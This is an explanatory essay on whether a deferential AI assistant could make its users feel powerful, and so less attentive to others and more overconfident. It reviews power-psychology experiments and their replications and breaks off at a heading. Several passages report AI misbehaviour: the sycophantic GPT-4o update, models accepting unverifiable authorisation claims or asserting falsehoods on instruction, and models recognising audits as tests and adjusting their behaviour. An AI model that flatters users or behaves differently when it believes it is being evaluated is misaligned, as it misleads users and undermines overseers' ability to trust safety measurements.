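# Does a deferential AI assistant affect its users' thinking the way power does?

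## What power means in psychology, and how an assistant could confer it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. A café owner who uses one every day might tell it to redo the menu, then to redo it again, and it complies each time. When she describes her plan to open a second branch, it calls the plan bold and well thought out. Few people in her life treat her like this. Since the 2000s psychologists have reported that people who feel powerful consider other people's viewpoints less and overrate their own judgement. Does the assistant give the café owner a little power, and if so, is that likely to change how she thinks?

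### Power, the feeling of power, status and self-esteem

*Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in groups and organisations, defines power as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". The resource has to matter to the weaker party, so a manager who picks the staff for a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want to join it. The weaker party also has to depend on the stronger one, so power shrinks when that party can get the resource elsewhere. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) similarly describes power as a capacity to change other people's states by providing or withholding resources, or by punishing.

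By that standard, the café owner has almost no power over her assistant. She can close the window or press the thumbs-down button, but the assistant does not depend on her approval the way an employee depends on wages. Whether language models have interests is disputed, and Anthropic takes the question seriously enough to include a chapter on welfare in its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If anyone depends on anyone here, the owner depends on the company that runs the assistant, but she could switch to a competitor, which limits the company's power over her.

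Under looser definitions, the user has more power. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as discretion plus the means to enforce one's will, and a deferential assistant certainly does what the user wants. But Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, a review of the experimental literature, points out that definitions based on influence confuse the control one person holds with the other person's readiness to comply. A user's influence over an assistant comes almost entirely from the assistant's readiness to comply.

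The café owner may well have a sense of power, which is a feeling that one can influence others. Psychologists measure it with the Personal Sense of Power Scale, eight statements on matters such as whether other people listen to the respondent and whether the respondent gets to decide. The feeling doesn't always match a person's actual circumstances. *It's All About Power*, which tested a German version of the scale, gives the example of an employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation without any formal position. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (2025) divides the feeling into perceived control over others and the capacity to resist unwanted influence from them. An assistant might strengthen the capacity to resist without adding any control, as when a café owner becomes more independent because she no longer has to ask her brother-in-law about tax.

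Status is the respect or admiration that other people accord someone. It depends entirely on their opinion, whereas a person can control a budget without being admired. Magee and Galinsky tie the deference of subordinates to status rather than power, which matters here because much of what an assistant offers looks like respect. Self-esteem is a person's opinion of their own worth and need not involve anyone else. A compliment on the second branch could raise the café owner's self-esteem, or make her feel respected, without changing how much influence she feels she has. These are not easy to separate, since several theorists whom Guinote cites believe that power works partly by raising self-esteem and confidence in one's own judgement.

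### Power over a machine

Fast and Schroeder (2020), in *Power and Decision Making*, applied this psychology to AI. They observed that throughout history people had experienced power in dealings with other people. Some AI systems, such as autonomous digital assistants, can seem like humans with little power, and to that extent people may feel powerful when using them. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, pointed out that users can also exercise power *through* an assistant, by telling it how to interview, pay or bargain with other people. That is power over people in the full sense of the definition, even if the user feels nothing about the assistant.

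The café owner's assistant defers to her, meaning that it obeys and agrees with her while asking for nothing in return. Obedience is doing what the user orders without objection. Agreement is endorsing what the user believes, has done or plans to do, and it becomes sycophancy when the agreement or flattery goes beyond what the facts or a fair judgement warrant. An assistant can do either without the other. It can rewrite the menu as ordered while warning that the prices are too low, or decline to draft a threatening letter to the landlord while agreeing that the landlord is a crook. Obedience resembles what people with power get, while agreement is closer to what people with status get and might leave a user feeling respected, or simply correct, rather than powerful.

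Fast and Schroeder thought it unclear whether feeling power over AI would have the same psychological consequences as feeling power over people, and there are good reasons for that doubt. Human subordinates have interests and give something up to obey, such as a free evening. They can resent an order, complain about it to colleagues, do the job badly on purpose, or resign. Keltner and colleagues (2008) built their model of power on this kind of two-way relationship, in which subordinates grant power, constrain it and form alliances. The café owner's AI assistant does not gossip about her or quit, whatever she types.

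These absences could weaken the effect or strengthen it. If obedience feels like power because the other person could have refused, then being obeyed by software may feel no more like power than using a dishwasher does. But a boss who fears resentment has a reason to keep wondering what the staff think. The café owner has no such reason with her assistant, so the effect on her could be stronger.

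The methods of power research make the proposal more plausible than the strict definition suggests. In one experiment that Guinote describes, participants judged applicants for an internship. Researchers told one group that its opinions would count for 30 per cent of the final decision, and the other that its opinions would count for nothing. In other studies, managers on fixed pay graded workers whose pay depended on the grades. In all of these studies, someone's outcome was at stake, or participants believed it was. But psychologists also make people feel powerful or powerless by having them write about a time they had or lacked power. Galinsky and colleagues used this recall task in their well-known 2006 experiments on perspective-taking. People doing the task control nobody, yet Guinote judges that the various methods generally have similar effects. If that is right, feeling powerful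 can produce the effects of power without actual control over others, and an assistant need only produce the feeling.

### How power might change thinking

In the approach–inhibition theory of Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, people with power encounter more rewards and fewer threats, which activates the behavioural approach system, a motivational system that drives the pursuit of rewards. Keltner and colleagues linked elevated power to good mood, attention to rewards, snap judgements and uninhibited social behaviour. People without power face punishment and constraint, which activate an inhibition system that makes them stop what they are doing and watch for trouble. An assistant that rarely criticises or refuses fits the description of a powerful person's surroundings fairly well. But on this theory, pleasant and unthreatening surroundings might have the same effects on someone who feels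 no power at all, which would make it hard to distinguish the effects of power from those of encouragement.

In *The social distance theory of power*, Magee and Smith found limits both in what the approach–inhibition theory can predict and in the direct evidence for its mechanisms. Their alternative begins with dependence. The person who depends less on the other feels more distant, and this distance affects how much people respond to others' mental states and how open they are to influence. It also leads to more abstract thinking, which the theory uses to explain effects on people's sense of certainty. Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues (2012) reported five experiments in *Power Increases Social Distance* and noted that there had been little direct evidence for the distance until then. The theory is hard to apply to assistants because someone who confides in a friendly chatbot every night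 may feel close to it, and closeness should weaken the effects the theory predicts.

In an older, simpler account by the psychologist Susan Fiske, people pay attention to those they depend on. The powerful depend less on others and are busy with other things, so they pay less attention. The café owner doesn't need to study her assistant's moods. This would explain her inattention to the assistant, but not to her husband or staff. Inattention to them would require spillover, a change in how people treat other humans that results from dealing with an AI.

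Fast and Schroeder name two ways that power affects decisions. It makes people more focused on their goals, and it activates expectations about social roles. As an example of the first, a café owner with power who is set on opening a second branch gives less thought to anything that doesn't serve that goal, including her staff's doubts. Guinote also puts goals at the centre, and on that view power need not make people selfish, since someone whose aim is to look after others should pursue that aim harder. The second effect leads people who find themselves in charge to behave as they think people in charge behave. An assistant could trigger the pursuit of goals just by removing obstacles. To trigger a role, it would presumably have to seem like a person of lower rank, so a humanlike voice should have more effect than a search box.

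### Why assistants agree, and how much they still do

Companies train assistants partly on people's approval. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two answers' scores. If raters choose the answer that agrees with them 55 times in 100, other things being equal, the gap in scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Developers commonly maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of the agreeable answer grow by a factor of e^(0.2/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and an assistant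 that used to agree half the time would agree 88 per cent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration of how a slight preference for agreement among raters can make an assistant agree much more often.

This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted ChatGPT replies that praised absurd business ideas and applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In a post of 2 May 2025, it explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

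Laboratories now test for sycophancy, and the scores have improved. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists GPT-4o at 14.5 and two versions of its successor GPT-5 at 5.2 and 4 (lower is better). Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, though "wet blanket" replies, which err in the opposite direction, became slightly more common. Obedience has not fallen in the same way. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its model Opus 5 had. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert falsehoods it judged fairly harmless.

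It is harder to tell how much the newest models flatter their users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best overall scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, in which one model tests another in simulated scenarios and a third grades the behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which describes the method, the grades cover roughly 30 kinds of behaviour, so the overall result can improve while any one of them gets worse. Models also notice when they are being tested. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice; the figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's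 behaviour. A café owner in late 2026 probably meets less flattery than she would have in April 2025, but how much less is uncertain, and she can still give the assistant as many orders as she likes.

### From deference to thinking

The proposal amounts to a causal chain: deference from an assistant raises the user's sense of power, and the raised sense of power then changes how the user thinks. One expected change is less perspective-taking, which means working out what another person sees, knows or feels. Another is overconfidence, or rating one's accuracy, ability or rank among others higher than the facts justify. Users might also take less advice, and researchers have a measure for that, the weight on advice:

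(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the café owner first expects 100 customers a day, hears 140 from an adviser and settles on 110, her weight on advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the adviser's figure.

Finding these symptoms in people who use assistants would not establish the chain. Someone who hears from a chatbot that she was right in a quarrel may become surer of it and less willing to apologise, as Cheng and colleagues found, but she might react the same way to a stranger's agreement, because she takes it as evidence. Praise can also lift her mood or self-esteem, and a ready answer spares her the effort of imagining the other side. None of these explanations requires a sense of power. The remedy depends on the cause, since a more accurate assistant would remove the effects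 if they come from bad evidence, but not if they come from users feeling powerful because the assistant obeys every order.

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. If users of a deferential assistant rate their confidence at 70 on average, users of a neutral one at 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, about 69 per cent of the deferential assistant's users would then be above the neutral group's average, compared with 58 per cent if d were 0.2. Smaller effects are harder to detect, so researchers need larger groups. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.5 by the usual standard of statistical significance, they need about 64 people in each group, and for a d of 0.2 they need nearly 400.

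Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. Suppose that deference raises the sense of power by 0.5 standard deviations, and that among people with the same assistant, each additional standard deviation of felt power is associated with 0.2 more overconfidence. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the total effect of deference on overconfidence is 0.3, the other 0.2 occurs in some other way. This estimate can be wrong because researchers can randomly assign assistants but not feelings. A kind reply may cheer a user up, and cheerfulness may raise both reported power and confidence. Researchers would then mistakenly attribute the added confidence to power. To test whether feeling powerful causes overconfidence, experimenters have to change the sense of power itself, which they had been doing without machines for years before anyone asked about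 assistants.

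## Power and perspective-taking: the 2006 experiments and their replications

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) did much to popularize the idea that power makes people worse at seeing things from other people's point of view. The short paper reported four experiments and a correlational study, all of which supported this idea. In the experiments, participants did the recall task and then a test of perspective-taking.

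### The letter, the restaurant and the faces

In Experiment 1, 57 students wrote about having or lacking power and then drew a capital E on their foreheads. An E that reads correctly from the drawer's side looks backwards to anyone else, so to draw one that others could read, the students had to imagine how they looked from the outside. A third of those who wrote about having power drew the E to read correctly from their own side, compared with 12 per cent of those who wrote about lacking it. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

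The task can't distinguish inability from indifference, since someone who has just remembered being in charge may know how the letter looks to others and not care. Galinsky and colleagues cautiously described the result as a weaker inclination to spontaneously adopt another person's visual perspective.

Experiment 2a tested whether people forget that others lack information they have themselves. After the recall task and two filler tasks, 42 students read about a colleague who has a poor meal at a fancy restaurant recommended by a friend, then writes to the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows this is sarcasm, but the friend wasn't there and has no way of knowing. Participants rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend. The high-power group averaged 3.74 and the low-power group 4.84, so people who had written about having power were more inclined to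 expect the friend to notice the sarcasm. The effect size d was 0.77, with a 95 per cent interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.12 to 1.41.

Experiment 2b found the same tendency. In Experiment 3, participants who had recalled having power judged other people's emotional expressions less accurately than a control group did. In the correlational study, people who scored higher on personal measures of power scored lower on perspective-taking.

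The experiments before Experiment 3 compared people who remembered having power with people who remembered lacking it, so the differences could come entirely from the second group. Someone who has just recalled being at a boss's mercy may think harder than usual about what other people know and want. Only Experiment 3 used a neutral comparison, which is the relevant one for the café owner because, without a deferential assistant, she would have an ordinary morning at work.

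### Many Labs 3

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated Experiment 2a on a much larger scale. They ran ten psychological studies at 20 universities in the United States and Canada, and ran most of them with an online sample too, mainly to find out whether results depend on when in the semester students take part. They asked the original researchers for materials and advice, and they thank Galinsky and Inesi, two of the 2006 paper's four authors, for suggestions on the design.

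In all, 2,969 people wrote about having or lacking power and rated the restaurant message. The high-power group averaged 3.75 and the low-power group 3.80, which gives a d of 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. This interval does not overlap the one around the original d of 0.77. If the original d were right, about 78 per cent of the high-power group would expect a more sarcastic reading than the average member of the low-power group did. The figure would be 54 per cent at a d of 0.10, the top of the new interval, and 50 per cent with no effect.

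The high-power averages in the two studies were almost identical, at 3.74 and 3.75, but the low-power average was 4.84 in the original and 3.80 in the replication. If the original finding was real, powerlessness may have made people more alert to what the friend did not know. The finding may also have been due to chance, since each group had only about 20 people.

Ebersole and colleagues looked for circumstances in which the effect might reappear. One of the 21 samples gave a significant result in the predicted direction, which is unremarkable for that many tests. The results varied between sites no more than expected from random sampling. Doing the power task early or late in the session, or early or late in the semester, made no difference. More than a third of participants failed a strict test of whether they had read some instructions, but the power result was much the same for those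 who passed. Participants were also slower to name the colour of a word when it spelled a different colour. This Stroop effect was strong (d = 0.88), so they were not simply clicking through.

Three of the ten original results replicated. Ebersole and colleagues concluded only that the other effects were indistinguishable from zero with these samples, materials and procedures. They did not call the original results false positives, and they pointed out that one version of an experiment cannot test a whole theory. That is fair, but the original authors chose the restaurant message as a test themselves, and with nearly 3,000 people, even an effect a fifth of the original size would have been easy to detect.

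Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) ran a smaller test of the letter E experiment, reported in the conference poster *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. They repeated the experiment in person and adapted it for American and British participants online. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33. In the original experiment, the odds of a self-oriented E were 33 to 67 in one group and 12 to 88 in the other, a ratio of about 3.6. Whichever group goes on top of the fraction, the replication interval rules out a ratio above about 1.8. A modest effect remains possible, and Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk called their evidence mixed.

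The 2006 paper has fewer direct replications than its fame would suggest. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the paper's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Many Labs 3 and records it as a failed replication. The entry includes no replication of the experiment on emotional expressions.

### Does the recall task work?

In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, including Galinsky, defended the recall task by arguing that it works only when the memory comes easily. They built on a 1991 experiment in which Schwarz and colleagues asked people for either 6 or 12 examples of their own assertiveness. The people who listed 12 rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed 6, presumably because the examples had been harder to find. By the same logic, someone who struggles to remember a time she had power may conclude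 that she seldom has any.

In three of their four experiments, online participants did the recall task, answered a question about something else, and then rated how easy it had been to remember. In the first experiment, with 97 people, those who recalled having power felt more confident than those who recalled lacking it, and the gap was widest among people who had remembered easily. In the second, 146 people said how quickly they would move out if their landlord asked them to leave. In the third, 100 people said how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. These two experiments found no overall effect of power, but recalling power made people more defiant toward the landlord and more accepting of speeding if they had remembered easily. There were weak signs of the opposite among people who had struggled to remember.

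The fourth experiment is the most convincing, because the researchers set the difficulty themselves by asking 202 people for either two memories or eight. Among people asked for two, the high-power group rated its confidence at an average of 5.26 out of 7 and the low-power group at 4.09 (d = 1.03). Among those asked for eight, the averages were 4.76 and 4.62. The group sizes are slightly worrying, because the easy version ended up with 116 people and the hard one with 86. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, and some people may have quit the hard version before finishing.

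None of these experiments measured perspective-taking, so they can only suggest why Many Labs 3 found no effect. Ebersole and colleagues had a rough check in the length of what people wrote. If hard memories produce short texts, the effect of power should have been larger among people who wrote more, and it was not (p = 0.53). But length is a poor measure of ease. In Lammers and colleagues' fourth experiment, people wrote more in the hard condition (285 characters on average, against 115) because they had to supply more memories. Even with a single memory, someone may write at length because it came back vividly or just to pad the text.

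The ease ratings give a better reason to doubt that difficulty explains Many Labs 3. In the three experiments with the ordinary recall task, average ease was above 5 on a 7-point scale, so most people seem to find the task fairly easy. Yet in two of the three, power had no significant effect on people with average ease. If difficulty does explain Many Labs 3, then either nearly everyone in it found the task unusually hard, or the effects among people with easy and hard memories cancelled out almost exactly at 20 universities and online. Such cancellation is possible, since small differences between sites would have gone unnoticed with about 135 people at each university, but there is no particular reason to think it happened.

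The recall task reliably changes what people write about, but it less reliably changes how powerful they think they were. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, used the task to test a claim that power improves golf putting, and found little or no effect on motor skill (d = 0.09 among 603 people). In their first experiment, some students described a time they had felt powerful over someone, and others described an encounter from the previous day. Independent raters scored the first group's essays at 5.43 for power on an 8-point scale and the second group's at 1.25. But when the students rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the averages were 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5. The gap was clearer in the second experiment, at 3.94 against 3.23.

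If the recall task often fails to make people feel more powerful, the null result in Many Labs 3 is weak evidence about how feeling powerful affects perspective-taking. Ebersole and colleagues reported no measure of how powerful their participants felt. The 2006 experiments used the same task, so their positive results would be equally weak evidence. Sturm and Antonakis have suggested that such experiments might also succeed because people who have just written about power may guess the study's purpose and play along. Lammers and colleagues replied that recalling eight memories should make the purpose more obvious than recalling two, yet recalling eight had the weaker effect.

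Doubts about the recall task also weaken the case that an assistant could affect its users just by making them feel powerful.

### What the pooled studies add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which reduces the influence of chance in any one sample. It does not by itself correct for publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null results. A study with 21 people in each group, about the size of Experiment 2a, reaches significance only if d is about 0.62 or more. If journals accepted only significant results in the predicted direction from studies of that size, the average published effect would be large even if power had no effect. How far a meta-analysis can be trusted therefore depends largely on whether it includes unpublished studies or corrects for their absence.

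The meta-analysis closest to the experiment on emotional expressions is by Hall and colleagues, and Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese summarise it in *Power and Social Information Processing*. It covers power broadly, including roles assigned by experimenters, priming, social class, dominant personality and rank in organisations. In studies of how accurately people infer others' traits or states, those with more power were neither more nor less accurate overall, even though these studies included the 2006 paper. People with more power were better at remembering information about others. Hall and colleagues included unpublished data and doctoral dissertations, which gives some protection against publication bias.

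The results differ by the kind of power. On standard tests, people of higher social class were better at inferring what others felt or meant. People whom experimenters put in a higher position remembered more of what others said. In live conversations, people in the higher position were worse at reading their partners, as the 2006 paper would predict, but methodological problems make that result doubtful. One difficulty with any live conversation is that an employee who hides her annoyance makes her boss look insensitive, however closely the boss is watching.

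Studies that use people's real rank face the problem of reverse causation. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite studies in which people higher up in an organisation read others more accurately, and one in which extraverts who were good at recognising emotions were more likely to emerge as leaders. If the skill helps people get promoted, managers could be better at it than their staff even if being a manager gradually makes them worse.

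Sabey and colleagues' *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) is a far larger meta-analysis, covering 1,712 effects from 813 samples and nearly 270,000 people. They concluded that the evidence supports the theory well, and that power influences behaviour mostly through feelings and less through thinking. People with more power felt more positive emotion and acted more boldly. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks power strengthens whatever is already there in a person. That would explain why the research links power to both helping and aggression.

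This support for the theory is compatible with the null result in Many Labs 3. Sabey and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about rewards and threats, quick and careful thinking, feelings, and bold or inhibited behaviour, and power could affect all of these without making people worse at taking another person's perspective. Neither the abstract nor the business school's account mentions a correction for publication bias, so it is hard to judge how much the reported associations might shrink if one were applied.

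Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled experiments on whether a momentary feeling of power makes people more or less helpful. Helping is only an indirect measure of perspective-taking, since people can understand someone's needs and ignore them. But this meta-analysis separates results by how the experiments created power, and it includes many unpublished studies. Across 48 papers with 106 effects and 14,871 people, power had no significant overall effect on helping. The table gives average effects for subsets of the studies as Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. Positive values mean that people with more power helped more.

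| Subset of studies | Effects | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tasks | 66 | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.17 |
| Assigned roles | 29 | −0.10 | −0.35 to 0.15 |
| Priming with concepts of power | 9 | −0.22 | −0.63 to 0.19 |
| Published | 70 | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.20 |
| Unpublished | 36 | −0.16 | −0.46 to 0.15 |
| Help that others could see | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Help that others could not see | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
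| Appeals to the helper's own benefit | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| Appeals to other people's benefit | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

Experiments that gave people an actual role did not find clearer effects on helping than those that used the recall task, which suggests that the recall task is not the main reason for the null results on helping. Publication bias also seems to have had little effect here, because the published and unpublished averages do not differ significantly.

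However, an average near zero can conceal strong effects in opposite directions, and single experiments in this collection produced values as far apart as −2.20 and 1.89. Power seems to make people help more when they get credit for it, and perhaps less when nobody sees. That would suggest powerful people remain well aware of how they look to others, which fits poorly with the idea that they stop considering other viewpoints.

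The evidence for this split is weaker than the averages suggest. Of the ten effects for visible help, four come from a thesis and an article by authors named Yang, with the same group sizes and the same proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same two experiments twice. Several entries in their list of studies also contain sign errors, such as an effect of −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) is a counter-example. It covered only helpful behaviour that brings the helper no gain in status, and power still increased that behaviour more than status did.

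*权力接近−抑制行为理论* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), a meta-analysis of 261 effects from 154 papers, separated the power people hold from the power they feel. Felt power better explained both bold and inhibited behaviour. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also had a direct effect that made them more inhibited. This may be because people in real positions of power have something to lose and others to answer to. If so, an assistant that made users feel powerful without giving them such a position might make them bolder without also making them more restrained. The meta-analysis measured behaviour, though, and bold people are not necessarily poor judges of what others think.

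### Power with and without responsibility

Power sometimes seems to make people more attentive, perhaps because leaders benefit from reading others well. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite research in which leaders who recognised emotions accurately had more satisfied subordinates and better ratings from their own superiors. They also describe a study in which people with illegitimate power spotted anger in others faster than people with legitimate power did, presumably because an angry subordinate might be about to challenge them.

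Schmid Mast and colleagues think the important distinction is whether people see their power as a responsibility towards others or as an opportunity to get more for themselves. In the meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues, people whose dominance was empathic and responsible read others more accurately, while those whose dominance was egoistic and aggressive tended to read others less accurately, though the latter result was not significant. If the two kinds have opposite effects, a study that mixes them could easily find no overall effect.

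Even attentive people can misjudge others by assuming that others resemble them. Schmid Mast and colleagues review experiments in which people with power judged other people's emotions to be closer to their own. After a power prime, participants who were extraverted or dishonest were also more inclined to see the same trait in others. The restaurant message was meant to measure something closer to this tendency than to accuracy on a test of facial expressions. A café owner who is thrilled about her second branch might notice her staff look tired and still assume they are as keen as she is.

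She is responsible for those staff, but with the assistant she has nobody to look after. If responsibility keeps powerful people attentive, power over the assistant would do less to keep her attentive than power over staff. However, the pooled evidence for that idea comes from differences in personality, and responsible people may have been better at reading others before they had any power.

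## Power, overconfidence and refusing advice

A second claim about power is that people who have it overrate what they know and what they can control, and therefore take less advice. The failed replications on perspective-taking do not settle this claim, because a person can read others well and still think too highly of her own judgement.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Suppose the café owner takes a ten-question quiz on food safety. She thinks she got eight answers right, but she got five. Psychologists call this overestimation.

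If she also believes she beat 80 of the 100 café owners who took the quiz, when she beat only 50, she has overrated her rank, which is called overplacement. PsyPost's *Why are people overconfident so often?* (2012) gives the example that 94 per cent of college professors think their work is above average. Most professors could be above the mean if a few did terrible work, but only half can be above the median.

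Overprecision is too much faith in the exactness of one's estimates. The owner might give a range for each of ten quantities, such as next month's electricity bill, and make each range wide enough that she is 90 per cent sure it contains the true figure. About nine of the ten ranges should then contain the true figure. If only five do, they are too narrow.

One kind of overconfidence can occur without the others. On a very hard quiz, someone might think she got four questions right when she got two, yet assume that most people got six. If most people also got two, she has overrated her score but underrated her rank. Rank matters most for advice, because the usual reason people ignore an adviser is that they think they know better.

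### Bets and dice

Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, reported five experiments on whether power makes people overrate the accuracy of their knowledge. They used the recall task in the first three, measured people's power at work in the fourth, and assigned people to high- or low-power roles in the fifth. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, report that some of the participants could bet on their ability to answer a set of extremely difficult questions before seeing them, and that those in the high-power group were more inclined to bet.

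If such a bet pays even money and the chance of winning is 20 per cent, the player loses an average of 60 cents for every dollar staked. Power did cost people money in these experiments. But people may make these bets because they enjoy gambling, even if they know the odds, and earlier research had linked power to taking more risks. Fast and colleagues also found that overconfident people with power did worse on tasks that tested accuracy, which a taste for gambling explains less easily.

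In the third experiment, the sense of power accounted statistically for the link between power and overconfidence, and mood did not. This lends some support to the idea that a deferential assistant could make users overconfident by making them feel powerful, and not just by improving their mood. The link disappeared in the fourth experiment when people were not thinking about their access to power, and in the fifth when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in the area they had power over. If the same holds for assistants, there should be no increase in overconfidence among users who give orders all day without thinking about their power, or among users whose questions keep reminding them how little they know about a subject such as tax.

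The Association for Psychological Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control* summarises four earlier experiments on a related illusion by Fast, Gruenfeld, Sivanathan and Galinsky. In one of them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), everyone in the high-power group chose to roll a die themselves, compared with 58 per cent of the low-power group. Who rolls a die doesn't affect the odds, so the researchers took the choice as a sign that people thought they could influence the result. That may be right, but participants had nothing to lose by rolling, and those who had just felt in charge may simply have liked doing it themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants the role of manager.

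### How power affects the use of advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), proposed that power makes people surer of their own answers, so they see less need for anyone else's. The opposite was also plausible, because if power makes people focus on their goals, a powerful person who wants the right answer should be keener to use good advice.

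In two of the four studies, students estimated tuition fees at American universities. Suppose a student guesses $30,000, sees that another student guessed $40,000, and settles on $31,900. The student has moved $1,900 towards advice that was $10,000 away, which is a weight of 0.19.

If the true fee is $36,000, the advice has cut the student's error from $6,000 to $4,100. Moving halfway to the adviser's guess, to $35,000, would have cut it to $1,000, because one guess was too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancelled out. People usually can't tell whether they or their adviser are closer, so researchers treat a weight of 0.5 as a sensible benchmark. Most people give advice less weight than that, whether or not they have power.

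The third study is the most informative because it had a neutral group. See and colleagues showed 254 adults photographs of three jars of coins and asked how much money each contained. Participants then wrote about having power, about lacking it, or, in the neutral group, about what they had eaten in the past three days. They rated their confidence in their estimates, saw another person's estimates, and could revise their own. The advice was always correct to the nearest dollar, though participants didn't know that.

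The average weight on advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.26 in the neutral group and 0.28 in the low-power group. Confidence followed the opposite order, at 4.32, 3.96 and 3.90 out of 7. The high-power group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So the effect seems to come from having power, whereas in the 2006 restaurant experiment it may have come from lacking it. The reported statistics imply a d of about 0.45 between the high- and low-power groups for the use of advice. Participants made their first estimates before the recall task, so power could not have changed their quality.

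In the fourth study, 126 students estimated seven tuition fees and received real guesses from earlier participants, some good and some bad. Students who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had recalled lacking it. Both groups overestimated how many of their seven answers were within $2,000 of the truth, the high-power group by an average of 2.84 and the low-power group by 2.14. This measures overestimation directly and involves no gambling.

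The evidence that power made people less accurate is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The high-power group's final guesses were off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group's by $8,748, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The result was clearer when final guesses were compared with the average of each person's first guess and the advice. Using that average would have reduced the high-power group's average error by $1,542 and the low-power group's by only $498.

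Confidence explains only some of this. When See and colleagues controlled for it, the estimated effect of power on the use of advice shrank by about half in the fourth study but by only about an eighth in the third. The two power groups rated their advisers' accuracy about equally, so the high-power group did not ignore advice because it thought the advisers were incompetent. Scores on a perspective-taking questionnaire in the third study did not predict who used the advice either, so most of the effect in that study remains unexplained.

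Both experiments used the recall task, so the doubts about that task apply here too. See and colleagues did check that it worked. In the third study, the high-power group rated its remembered situation at 6.9 for power on a 9-point scale, against 3.5 in the low-power group. But participants were rating how the situation had made them feel at the time, and someone can remember being a powerful shift manager without feeling any more powerful during the experiment.

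The other two studies measured power instead of using the task. In one, 208 people about to start a business degree rated their own power at work, including their say over hiring and bonuses, and about four colleagues of each person rated how open that person was to other people's opinions. The unadjusted correlation between power and openness was −0.09, which is not significant. It became significant, at −0.12, only after adjusting for gender, how long the colleagues had worked with the person, and whether they considered the person a good leader. In the other study, of 63 students, those who scored higher on sense of power took less advice, with a correlation of −0.33. Power could have caused this, but naturally self-assured people might both report more power and take less advice.

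### A paper with a doubtful author

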